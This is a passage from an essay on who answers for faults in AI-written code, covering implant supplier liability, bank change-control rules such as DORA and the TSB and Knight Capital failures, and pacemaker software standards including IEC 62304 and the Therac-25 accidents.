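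A tool maker has the same difficulty. A routine that waits 800 milliseconds and then sends a pulse could run in a pacemaker or a garden light, and a delay that is harmless in the light could kill a patient. Only the pacemaker company can test the routine with the real battery, electrodes and backup circuit. The Oxford Political Review article notes that if AI companies had to answer for misuse, they would have to police their users. For a coding tool, this could mean inspecting customers' private code. But the tool maker sometimes has more information than it might claim, because an agent often reads the whole project before changing anything, and a pacemaker project is likely to contain the word "pacemaker".

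Liability might also make tool makers withdraw from the markets where mistakes do the most harm. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, use a simple model to describe how this could happen. Suppose a supplier can make extra units of some input at no cost, and the most that each customer in a risky market would pay for a unit ranges evenly from zero to €100. The supplier earns the most by charging €50, and half the customers buy. If each sale also brings an expected €40 in legal costs, the most profitable price rises to €70 and only 30% buy. Once the expected legal costs per sale exceed €100, no customer would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves this market and continues to serve its safer ones.

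### The medical implant suppliers

Something very similar happened with American medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek made the country's leading artificial jaw joint. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont, which earned a few thousand dollars in total from them. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had plenty of money. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won all those that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

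In January 1993 DuPont told customers, in a letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year. Other suppliers left too. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new inventions by counting 46,645 American medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. They sorted the patents into narrow technical categories and compared the implant categories with the rest, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had their own safety scandals. After 1990, non-implant categories averaged 2.06 patents a year each. Implant categories had averaged 0.52 fewer before then, so they would have averaged 1.54 if that gap had stayed the same. They fell short of this by 0.56, a drop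 of 36%.

Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the number of implant operations, which suggests that patients had not simply become afraid of implants. Patenting also fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which could buy more easily from suppliers outside the United States. This is good evidence that the loss of suppliers caused much of the decline in patenting. Inventions in the materials did not decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this rough figure does not fully count the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

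Congress responded in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. Its central section, *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* (U.S. Code, 2023), generally makes a supplier liable for an implant only if it made or sold the implant itself, or supplied material that did not meet the contract or agreed specifications. Four or five years later, implant patenting by American firms returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. The Act may have caused this, but implant makers had also been finding new materials and giving suppliers stronger indemnities.

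Lawsuits against the manufacturers of finished devices seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. A firm facing a major group of lawsuits over one category of product was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in that category while the lawsuits continued. They lasted about seven years on average. But applications in the firm's other categories were unaffected, applications in the sued category recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the newer devices were safer. The implant crisis therefore mainly shows the danger of suing suppliers, and gives little reason to shield the firm that ships the product.

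### How closely coding tools resemble implant materials

In their study of suppliers, Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. They expect trouble when a rich supplier serves many markets, many of its customers are small firms that could go bankrupt, and the risks are hard to predict or divide by contract. All these conditions apply to coding tools. Pacemaker code must be a very small part of a large AI company's sales, so the company could ban such work in its terms and lose little revenue. It would be much less likely to stop selling coding tools, because they are a large part of its business.

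The parallel is weaker on fault. DuPont sold a standard material and had no say in the shape of the jaw joint, and it won in court. A coding agent may choose the design, write the faulty line and write the test that misses it. The 1998 Act protects suppliers who stay out of designing, testing and producing the implant, and an agent may do some of each. DuPont also could not have made Vitek's joints safe by improving its material once for everybody, whereas an AI company can sometimes remove a fault from all its customers' future code by retraining a model.

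This favours limited sharing of liability. The firm that ships the product would answer for faults that depend on its use, such as a pulse that reaches the heart too late. The tool maker would contribute when its model has a recurring fault that the maker knew or should have known about and neither fixed nor disclosed. The maker would then face little risk of liability for a customer's vague prompt, so it would have less reason to stop supplying medical device firms.

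Under the 1998 Act, liability depended partly on whether the material met its specifications. A laboratory can measure whether a plastic has the specified strength and purity, but no tool maker publishes a comparable specification for the code its model will write. Until one does, a court would have to decide case by case whether a mistake was a defect in the tool or the kind of error that every user knows to expect.

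## What bank rules require of code that moves money

Financial regulators already hold banks responsible for the software they run, even though courts have yet to decide how much of the blame belongs to the makers of coding agents. In Britain, a named manager may also have to answer for that software personally. The regulators' rules cover testing, approving and reversing software changes in some detail, but rarely mention who or what writes the code.

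### How a payment becomes final

Suppose a wholesaler in Dublin wants to pay a supplier in Milan €10,000 immediately. The wholesaler's bank deducts €10,000 from the wholesaler's account and sends a payment message to a settlement system, such as T2, which the euro area's central banks run. T2 checks that the Dublin bank has enough money in its account at the central bank, moves €10,000 from there to the Milan bank's account, and confirms the payment. The Milan bank then adds €10,000 to the supplier's balance.

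Finality protects the Milan bank if the Dublin bank fails that afternoon. Under some countries' older insolvency laws, a bankruptcy took effect from the start of the day, so a liquidator could reclaim payments the bank had made that morning. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended this for the systems it covers. Each system's rules now set when a payment becomes final, and a bankruptcy after that point does not undo it.

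### How one payment becomes two

Networks sometimes lose messages. Suppose the Dublin bank's program sends the €10,000 payment and waits ten seconds for a confirmation that never comes. The network may have lost the payment message, in which case no money has moved, or T2 may have made the payment and the network lost the confirmation. The program cannot determine which happened. The supplier may go unpaid if the program stops there, or receive €20,000 if it sends the payment again.

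The usual solution is a unique reference, which programmers call an idempotency key. The program creates and saves the reference before its first attempt, then sends it with every attempt. The receiving system keeps a list of the references it has processed. If a reference is already on the list, the system returns the original result without moving the money again.

A coding agent could get this wrong in several ways that look right in a diff:

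- The program creates the reference inside the loop that retries the payment, so every attempt has a new one. A wrapper that refuses repeated references would let the second payment through.
- The program keeps the reference only in memory and loses it when the server restarts.
- The receiving system checks its list and adds the new reference in two separate steps, so two copies that arrive together both pass.
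- The receiving system clears its list every night, and a retry the next morning pays again.

All four versions work correctly as long as the network does. To find the faults, a tester has to cut the connection after the money has moved but before the confirmation arrives, or restart a server at an awkward moment.

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's British bank repeated about 75,000 payments from 2,000 business customers, worth £130 million. It blamed a scheduling problem. The duplicates came out of the bank's own funds, and it had to ask other banks to help recover the money from the recipients.

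The law also usually places the loss on the bank first. The Dublin wholesaler agreed to only one payment, so EU payment law generally requires its bank to refund the second. American law on wire transfers likewise lets a bank charge its customer only once.

### What must always be true

Engineers protect payment systems with invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every transaction. The best known is that debits equal credits. If the wholesaler has €50,000 and the supplier has €5,000, a €10,000 payment leaves them with €40,000 and €15,000, and the total is still €55,000. If a server crashes after taking the money from one account but before adding it to the other, €10,000 disappears, so the program must make both changes or neither.

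A double payment satisfies this invariant, because the total is still correct when the wholesaler ends up with €30,000 and the supplier with €25,000. The bank therefore also needs an invariant that each instruction takes effect at most once. Every instruction must end as either settled or reported as failed, and no payment may take an account below its agreed limit. Nobody may edit a settled entry, so the program has to correct a mistake with a new entry in the opposite direction. (Banks must still delete personal data they no longer need, which Danske Bank failed to do.) The bank's own records must also match those of the settlement system.

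The head of payments can check this list without reading any code, and a firm can test the code against it with millions of random payments. Payment code is therefore one of the better examples for the view that evidence can replace understanding. But the invariants don't settle every question, such as what to do with a payment that arrives before the cut-off and clears the fraud check after it.

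### The two-hour rule for settlement systems

The operators of shared systems such as T2 follow the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which international committees of central banks and securities regulators published in 2012. National authorities put the principles into effect through their own rules. An operator must settle payments with finality by the end of the day they are due, and preferably sooner. Its board must make sure the operator manages operational risks and tests its systems after significant changes. The operator must also plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a disruption, and to finish the day's settlement even in extreme circumstances.

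Two hours is very little time to diagnose code that nobody has read. The operator can often go back to the previous version, but that does not reverse payments that are already final, and the old version may be unable to read records that the new one wrote. If the fault has corrupted the accounts, restarting quickly could settle thousands more wrong payments. Under 2016 guidance on cyber-attacks, operators should use judgment about resuming so that they do not make things worse. The operator therefore has to work out quickly which records it can still trust.

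### DORA

The Dublin bank's own software comes under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. DORA gives a bank's management body, usually its board, "ultimate responsibility" for the risks of its technology. Directors must approve and oversee the bank's arrangements for managing those risks and keep their knowledge up to date, but they do not have to be able to read code.

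DORA requires the bank to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to its systems. Under more detailed rules from 2024, whoever approves a change must be independent of whoever requests or makes it. The bank must also plan how to abandon a change that goes wrong, and must reassess emergency changes afterwards. A coding agent that wrote, approved and released its own change to the payment cut-off would break the independence rule. The rules do not expressly require a human approver, so a bank might argue that a second agent, run by a separate team, was independent enough. If both agents used the same model, they could easily miss the same fault, and a supervisor would have good reason to object.

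The detailed rules also require "source code reviews", described as covering static testing (analysing the code without running it) and dynamic testing (running it). Software tools can do both, so a bank could plausibly comply without anyone having read every line, though it would still have to deal with the weaknesses its tools found.

Code that nobody has read becomes more of a problem after a failure. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Its final report, due about a month after an interim one, must identify the root cause. Reporting that the agent made a mistake would hardly be enough, because the supervisor will want to know what the mistake was and why the bank's tests missed it.

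DORA also leaves the bank fully responsible for what it buys from suppliers. A liability limit in a tool maker's terms of service may determine who pays in the end, but it does not reduce the bank's duties to its supervisor. The bank must register its technology suppliers, check them before signing, and have a plan for leaving those that support important functions. These rules probably cover a subscription to a coding agent. If the bank's developers could no longer maintain the payment system without the agent, Ronacher's worry about depending on one powerful model would become a regulatory matter, and the bank would need a realistic plan for losing the agent.

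Some national regulators have mentioned AI-generated code directly. Germany's BaFin issued guidance on 18 December 2025 to help firms apply DORA when they use AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. The guidance is mostly about AI systems, which banks must include in their ordinary risk management and review at least once a year, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*. But BaFin also asks firms to take particular care with AI-assisted code generation, which may introduce hidden dependencies or vulnerabilities, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026).

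Australia's regulator has been more specific. APRA (2026) wrote to the industry in April with findings from a late-2025 review of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. It expects "robust security testing" of AI-generated code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026), and Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter* lists such code among the letter's cyber concerns. But security testing looks for ways an attacker could get in, and may well miss a retry that sends the same payment twice.

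### Britain's senior managers and the TSB migration

Since 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the rules took effect.

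This is one answer to the moral crumple zone, because it makes a manager personally responsible rather than the engineer who approves the code change. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. For technology, the best guide is the failure of TSB's new computer system.

When the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, TSB still rented its systems from its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group. In April 2018, TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new platform built by Sabadell's technology company, SABIS. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately. Many people could not access their accounts, and some saw other customers' details. TSB did not return to normal until December. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the bank had tested the platform's performance in only one of the two data centres that would run it.

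In December 2022 regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, on top of the £32.7 million it had paid customers in compensation. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier SABIS properly. The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not settled. Before the move SABIS had written to confirm that it was ready, but parts of its letter described what it and its subcontractors expected to do rather than what they had done.

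The regulator expected Abarca to find out whether SABIS's assurances were supported by evidence, but not to read the platform's code himself. An agent's message that all tests have passed resembles SABIS's letter, and a manager who forwards it to the board without asking what the tests covered would be in a weak position. A manager who had asked, kept the answers and acted on any warnings would have a much better defence, even if the code proved faulty.

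### Knight Capital

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. People had written all of its code. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, published a detailed account of the failure in 2013.

Knight had a program that broke customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the stock exchange. That July its developers added code for a new type of trading. They switched it on with a "flag", a yes-or-no setting in each order, which had previously switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 its developers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

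A technician then copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last one, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened, the eighth server still treated the flag as the signal to start Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

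The Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have automatic limits on their orders. One of the accounts that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight's systems didn't stop trading when the account went over it. The Commission also criticised Knight for having no written procedure for a second person to check the installation.

Reading the new code carefully would not have revealed that it was missing from a server. But someone who knew the program's history might have warned against reusing the flag, and would probably not have removed the working code in the middle of the crisis. Knight's program was partly dead in Naur's sense, even though people had written it. Even without knowledge of Power Peg, a simple program that stopped trading at a fixed loss would have saved most of the money.

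### Is a coding assistant a "model"?

American bank regulators have long told banks to have independent experts test mathematical models, such as those that estimate which borrowers will default, before relying on them. Under new guidance that the three main federal agencies issued on 17 April 2026, a coding assistant does not count as a model, so this expectation does not apply to it.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce "quantitative estimates". It excludes rule-based software that uses no such theories, so a payment routine is not a model. A coding assistant is not a model either. It is built on statistics, but it produces program text rather than estimates, and a footnote excludes all generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". But a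 program that scores borrowers may well be a model even if an AI agent wrote it, because the definition does not depend on who wrote the program.

This leaves the coding agent and the payment code outside the guidance. Even for models, regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, although they can act against unsafe practices. According to the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover. Examiners also have a general handbook on how banks develop and change software, which applies whatever tools the developers used.

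The gap may not last. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these tools, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

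### The Financial Stability Board and the European Central Bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's twelve practices and describes them as voluntary. They range from oversight by a firm's board to managing suppliers, and none is specifically about AI-generated code.

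The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), briefly addressed AI-generated code, warning that "defective application codes generated by AI" could damage system availability and data integrity. It recommended secure coding and code reviews, but as part of designing AI systems. Its advice on payments concerned agents that make transactions themselves. It suggested that a person should approve transactions above a certain value, and that firms could keep agents from using payment systems directly.

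The final version is stricter about agents. It calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval of agents' actions and drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Such approval rules can miss the risk from AI-generated code. A bank may require a person to approve every payment an agent makes, while a routine the same agent wrote makes thousands of payments an hour without human approval.

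The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has also concentrated on AI systems. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of its supervisory board, mentions coding once, as one of the ways banks' technology departments use generative AI. Machado said that "AI does not dilute responsibility" and argued that a bank cannot control an AI model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms useful to decision-makers. He did not say whether the same applied to ordinary code that a model had written, but it would be odd to accept less for a payment routine.

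### What banks say about their own use

More than 85% of the large banks under the European Central Bank's supervision already used some form of AI, according to Machado, but this figure includes everything from fraud detection to chatbots. Banks' statements about coding mostly concern saving time. In March 2025, JPMorgan Chase said that a coding assistant had made its engineers 10% to 20% more productive. That July, Goldman Sachs announced a trial of the coding agent Devin alongside its 12,000 or so developers. Citigroup said in October 2025 that AI had reviewed code more than a million times that year and was saving developers about 100,000 hours a week.

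The FSB's draft describes an unnamed international insurer that used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025. About 80% of its developers used the tool. The draft also reports that some banks have made significant savings.

By June 2025, Morgan Stanley's AI tool had turned nine million lines of old code into plain-English specifications for developers to work from, saving an estimated 280,000 hours. If the specifications are accurate, they can help a bank regain some understanding of programs whose developers left long ago.

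The companies reported these figures themselves, and none of them measures how much code went live without being read or how often it failed. Yadav (2026) argues in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that banks can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability, and so need new ways to verify changes.

### The bank outages of November 2026

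In mid-November 2026, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble using their accounts. Microsoft, Apple and several government agencies had failures the same week, but officials said the outages were not connected to one another. Bank executives privately told members of Congress that rushed security fixes were to blame, according to three anonymous sources in a Washington Sun report. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but had not verified it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the bank outages to badly installed fixes, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*.

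If these accounts are right, AI's role was to find the flaws. Banks now use AI models to search their own systems for weaknesses and hurry to fix what the models find, because attackers have similar tools. The reports do not establish who or what wrote the fixes, so the outages are not evidence that AI-generated code failed.

Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff repair weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

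A bank in this position has to choose between leaving a known flaw unfixed and installing a fix it has barely tested. The FSB's draft advises banks to install fixes "promptly but securely" and, where that is impossible, to block the attack another way until they can. DORA's procedure for emergency changes lets a European bank act first and finish its assessment later. Neither can specify how many hours of testing a bank should give up. As agents write more code and other agents find more flaws in it, people who approve changes will face this choice more often.

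### What the rules block, slow and leave open

In the EU, a bank may not let a single agent write, approve and release changes to its payment system, or release a change without testing it and planning how to withdraw it. British managers who allowed either could be personally fined if something went wrong. Amazon reportedly required a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but none of these regimes does.

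The rules slow down the use of unread code in payment systems without banning it. An agent might write the new cut-off in ten minutes, but a European bank would still need an independent approval, test results, a way to restore the old version, and staff who could trace the root cause if payments went out twice. Much of this work is easier for someone who understands the code. A bank with excellent tests and detailed logs might manage without such a person, but it would take a risk that its supervisor could later judge unreasonable.

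Banks have more freedom with code that cannot move money. DORA's change controls still apply, but they depend on the level of risk, so an internal charting tool needs much less checking than a payment routine. A bank can also use agents to write tests, explain old programs or look for flaws, provided it treats the agent's maker as a supplier and controls what the agent can access.

American banks have the widest discretion, because the new guidance covers neither the agent nor the routine it writes. An American supervisor could still object to a careless release, but the bank would have less warning of what counts as careless. Regulators in all three places have not yet decided whether a bank may run a thoroughly tested payment routine that no person has read. Until one of them does, the decision falls to the bank's board and, in Britain, also to the manager whose statement of responsibilities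 covers the bank's technology.

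## What medical device rules require of code in a pacemaker

A pacemaker manufacturer must get permission before it sells the device, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or from an independent certification body in the European Union. To get it, the manufacturer must document how it designed and checked the software. A bank can usually put new payment code into use without asking its regulator first, and bank rules require far less evidence about each piece of code. Neither set of rules specifies who or what must write the code.

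### One requirement and two ways to get it wrong

The main requirement of a simple pacemaker is to deliver a pulse if it senses no heartbeat within a set interval. Suppose a doctor sets the minimum rate to 60 beats a minute, which makes the interval 1,000 milliseconds. The software starts a timer at each heartbeat or pulse. If the electrode in the heart senses a natural beat before the interval ends, the software restarts the timer without sending a pulse.

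The code that decides when to send a pulse takes only a few lines, but an agent could still make a serious mistake in it. Small devices often keep time by counting milliseconds in a number with 32 binary digits, which reaches its maximum after 49.7 days and returns to zero. An agent might set the deadline for the next pulse by adding 1,000 to the time of the last beat. If that beat came just before the clock returned to zero, the deadline may be a number the clock can never reach, and the pacemaker would then send no pulse. A month of continuous testing would not reveal the fault. An engineer who knows small devices would probably spot it in the code, and would measure the time since the last beat instead.

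A routine can also meet the requirement as written and still be dangerous. Electrical noise from a chest muscle or a damaged wire can look like a heartbeat. If the routine restarts its timer each time it detects this noise, the patient may get no pulses. Pacemakers therefore need a second rule for signals that arrive too fast to be heartbeats, such as one that ignores them and sends pulses at a fixed rate.

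### Hazard analysis

Manufacturers look for such dangers by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. They work out how a fault could lead to harm. For example, if the software misses its deadline, a patient whose heart does not beat by itself gets no pulse and could faint or die. Manufacturers then estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it, preferably by making the design safer, otherwise by adding a protective feature, and only as a last resort by warning users.

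To guard against a missing pulse, the manufacturer might add a separate timer circuit that takes over if the software has neither sent a pulse nor reported a heartbeat for 1.5 seconds. The manufacturer then has to show that the circuit works and creates no new danger.

People can do much of this without seeing the code, because they start from what could happen to the patient. But IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires the manufacturer to identify which parts of the software could contribute to each danger, and how. Someone who has not read the pulse routine can write "the timer fails" but is unlikely to write "the clock returns to zero after 49.7 days". This step is therefore less thorough when nobody has read the code, even if the paperwork looks complete.

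### Therac-25

The best-known argument for a backup that does not depend on software comes from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, published by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner in 1993, is the standard account.

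An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which it reused from older machines. One programmer had developed the software over several years and left little documentation.

Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the correction, but if the operator finished editing within about eight seconds, part of the software missed it. The machine then fired a dangerously strong beam and displayed only "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault after the first accident, but the hospital's physicist and the operator did so after the second, by practising until they could type fast enough.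 The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but its independent circuits had kept it from hurting anyone.

A fault similar to the one in the pacemaker's clock caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the software repeatedly added one to a small counter, and it checked the position of a part in the beam's path only when the counter was not zero. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check.

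In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the part and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer.

People wrote all of this code. Leveson and Turner thought it was a mistake to focus on individual bugs, because almost any complex program can behave unexpectedly. They blamed AECL's overconfidence in its software, poor documentation and lack of independent safeguards. A manufacturer that ships unread code because it has passed every test so far could easily become overconfident in the same way.

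### The highest safety class

IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer to assume that its software will fail and to choose a safety class based on the harm that could follow, so it can't use odds like AECL's to justify a lower class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says manufacturers often overlook that this assumption applies only to choosing the class. Software is class C if its failure could kill or seriously injure someone, class B if it could cause only a minor injury, and class A if it poses no unacceptable risk.

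The pulse routine belongs in class C, even with the backup timer. The manufacturer may take account of safeguards outside the software when classifying the routine, but the timer can only supply missing pulses. It cannot stop a pulse that comes at the wrong point in a heartbeat, and a mistimed pulse can occasionally set off a lethal rhythm.

For class C, the manufacturer must write a detailed design for every software unit, meaning every part it does not divide further. The other classes do not require this, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). The design of the pulse routine should specify how the clock counts, what happens when it returns to zero and which signals count as heartbeats. According to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a complete design saves programmers from making "ad hoc design decisions". A complete design would also save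 a coding agent from making them.

The benefit depends on people settling the design before the agent writes the code. An agent could instead write the code first and then produce a design document from it. That document would describe the code accurately, including the faulty deadline, and would look the same to an auditor as one written beforehand. IEC 62304 does not prescribe the order of work, but it does require the manufacturer to verify the design, which would be hard to do well if nobody understood why the routine needed a clock that never runs out.

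The manufacturer must then check the finished unit against set criteria. For class C these include, where appropriate, the order of events, the starting values of variables and behaviour at boundary values. A tester can find the fault in two seconds by setting the clock just below its maximum, which is a boundary value, but only if they know the clock has one.

The standard lets the manufacturer choose how to do these checks, so the manufacturer could use tests and automated analysis without anyone reading the routine. Test records must identify the tester, but the standard does not require a record of who or what wrote the code. The FDA's guidance puts more weight on reading the code. It recommends evaluating the source code, often through inspections, before testing begins, and warns that testing alone is usually not enough. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another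 approach that satisfies the law.

### The traceability record

The manufacturer also needs traceability, a record linking each requirement to the design, code, risk control and test that carry it out. For the pulse, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Danger | The patient has no heartbeat because no pulse arrives |
| Risk control | A separate timer circuit takes over after 1.5 seconds |
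| Requirement | If the pacemaker senses no heartbeat within 1,000 milliseconds, it delivers a pulse |
| Detailed design | The routine measures the time since the last beat, including when the clock returns to zero |
| Code | The function that compares this time with the interval |
| Tests | A beat at 990 milliseconds prevents a pulse; without a beat, a pulse comes at 1,000; both hold as the clock returns to zero |

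The FDA recommends following these links in both directions, so the manufacturer can confirm that each requirement has code and tests, and that every function in the code has a reason to be there. Unread code causes the most trouble when tracing from the code back to the requirements. An agent might add an unrequested power-saving mode that slows the clock at night. Every requirement would still have its code and its test, but the extra function would appear nowhere in the record.

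A tool can list functions that have no link to a requirement, and an agent can add the missing links. Somebody still has to judge whether those links are correct. The agent could link the power-saving mode to a requirement about battery life, for example, and the link would look reasonable even if it were wrong.

Pradeep argues that AI breaks the first link in this chain, authorship, because a developer who accepts a generated function is its author in name only. But the chain in IEC 62304 does not include an author. The quality rules do require competent staff and approval of the design before the manufacturer relies on it, so the record will include someone's name but won't show how much that person understood.

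Before release, the manufacturer must complete its checks, list the known faults, explain why they are acceptable, and document the procedure and tools that produced the software. IEC 62304 has no equivalent of the tool qualification that aviation requires, but for class C software the manufacturer must name its development tools in its plan. A cautious manufacturer would include the coding agent and its version.

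### Is AI-generated code "software of unknown provenance"?

IEC 62304 has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. It covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, such as a commercial operating system, and previously developed software that lacks adequate records of how it was made.

An open-source library that an AI agent adds to the project is certainly SOUP. Innolitics uses the term for these third-party parts when it describes how to clean up a vibe-coded program. The code that the agent writes itself can also seem to belong in this category, since nobody may know why it is written as it is. A prototype that a group of doctors vibe coded last year without keeping records might qualify as previously developed software.

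A pulse routine that an agent writes for this pacemaker today fits neither description of SOUP, because it is not generally available and the manufacturer can keep any records it wants while the agent works. If a manufacturer could make code count as SOUP by failing to keep records, it could avoid the detailed design required for class C. An auditor would be right to reject that classification.

Classifying the agent's code as SOUP would help little anyway. A manufacturer that uses SOUP in high-risk software must specify what the software has to do, record its supplier and version, and study the supplier's published list of faults. For an operating system that thousands of firms use, that list may reflect years of use. Nobody else has used the agent's pulse routine, so no list exists. The manufacturer would have to rely on its own tests or on safeguards around the routine, such as a wrapper.

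### Approval in the United States

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Pacemakers generally belong to class III, the riskiest, and need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence. Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

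According to Innolitics, the FDA sees only the documents that describe the code, never the code itself. For software that could kill someone if it failed, FDA guidance from 2023 recommends submitting the design specification and the results of unit tests. A reviewer could therefore see nearly everything in the traceability record except the function's code. If the design document described a safe clock but the code contained a faulty one, the reviewer would probably not know.

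Innolitics argues that the FDA will accept AI-generated code as it has accepted other new ways of making software. It counted 2,589 clearances of standalone medical software between 2016 and April 2026. The cleared products included programs without a screen display and programs that teams had developed in short cycles, both of which some people had expected the FDA to reject. But about 64% of the products were for radiology, where a doctor can usually look at the same image and disagree with the software. A pacemaker acts without anyone checking its decision. None of Innolitics's examples is an implant, and it doesn't claim that an AI wrote any of their code. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the FDA would approve code that controls a pacemaker's pulses if nobody had read it.

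Besides getting FDA approval, manufacturers must follow the agency's quality rule. Since 2 February 2026, that rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones. The manufacturer must plan the design, check the result against the design requirements, test that the device suits its users and control later changes. FDA inspectors can visit the manufacturer to check that it does.

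### Whether the FDA's rules reach the coding agent

ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in production and quality management, to show that it is fit for its intended use. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how to do this. It covers AI tools used in production or quality management, as well as tools that test such systems. It makes no recommendations on verifying the software in the device itself and refers manufacturers to the 2002 guidance for that.

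An agent that writes test scripts for a factory's control system is clearly covered. An agent that writes the pulse routine is a harder case, because the routine is device software but the agent is not. One could argue that design is part of quality management, so a tool that automates it needs validation. The 2002 guidance similarly applied the old rule to software that automated device design. But the new guidance does not discuss coding agents. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that when the FDA finalised an earlier version in September 2025, it left some of the industry's concerns about validating certain tools unresolved.

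If the guidance did apply, a manufacturer would have to do much more to justify unread code. The FDA compares two versions of a program that orders materials for a factory. In one, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a mistake should not endanger patients. In the other, the program also checks the materials, and the FDA puts it in the highest risk category. By the same reasoning, an agent whose pulse routine goes to a qualified reviewer poses less risk than one whose routine goes straight into the pacemaker. This depends on the reviewer really checking the code, which is doubtful if they approve thousands of lines a day.

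A discussion paper that the FDA published in 2026 concerns generative AI inside medical devices, so it does not answer this question.

### Changes after approval

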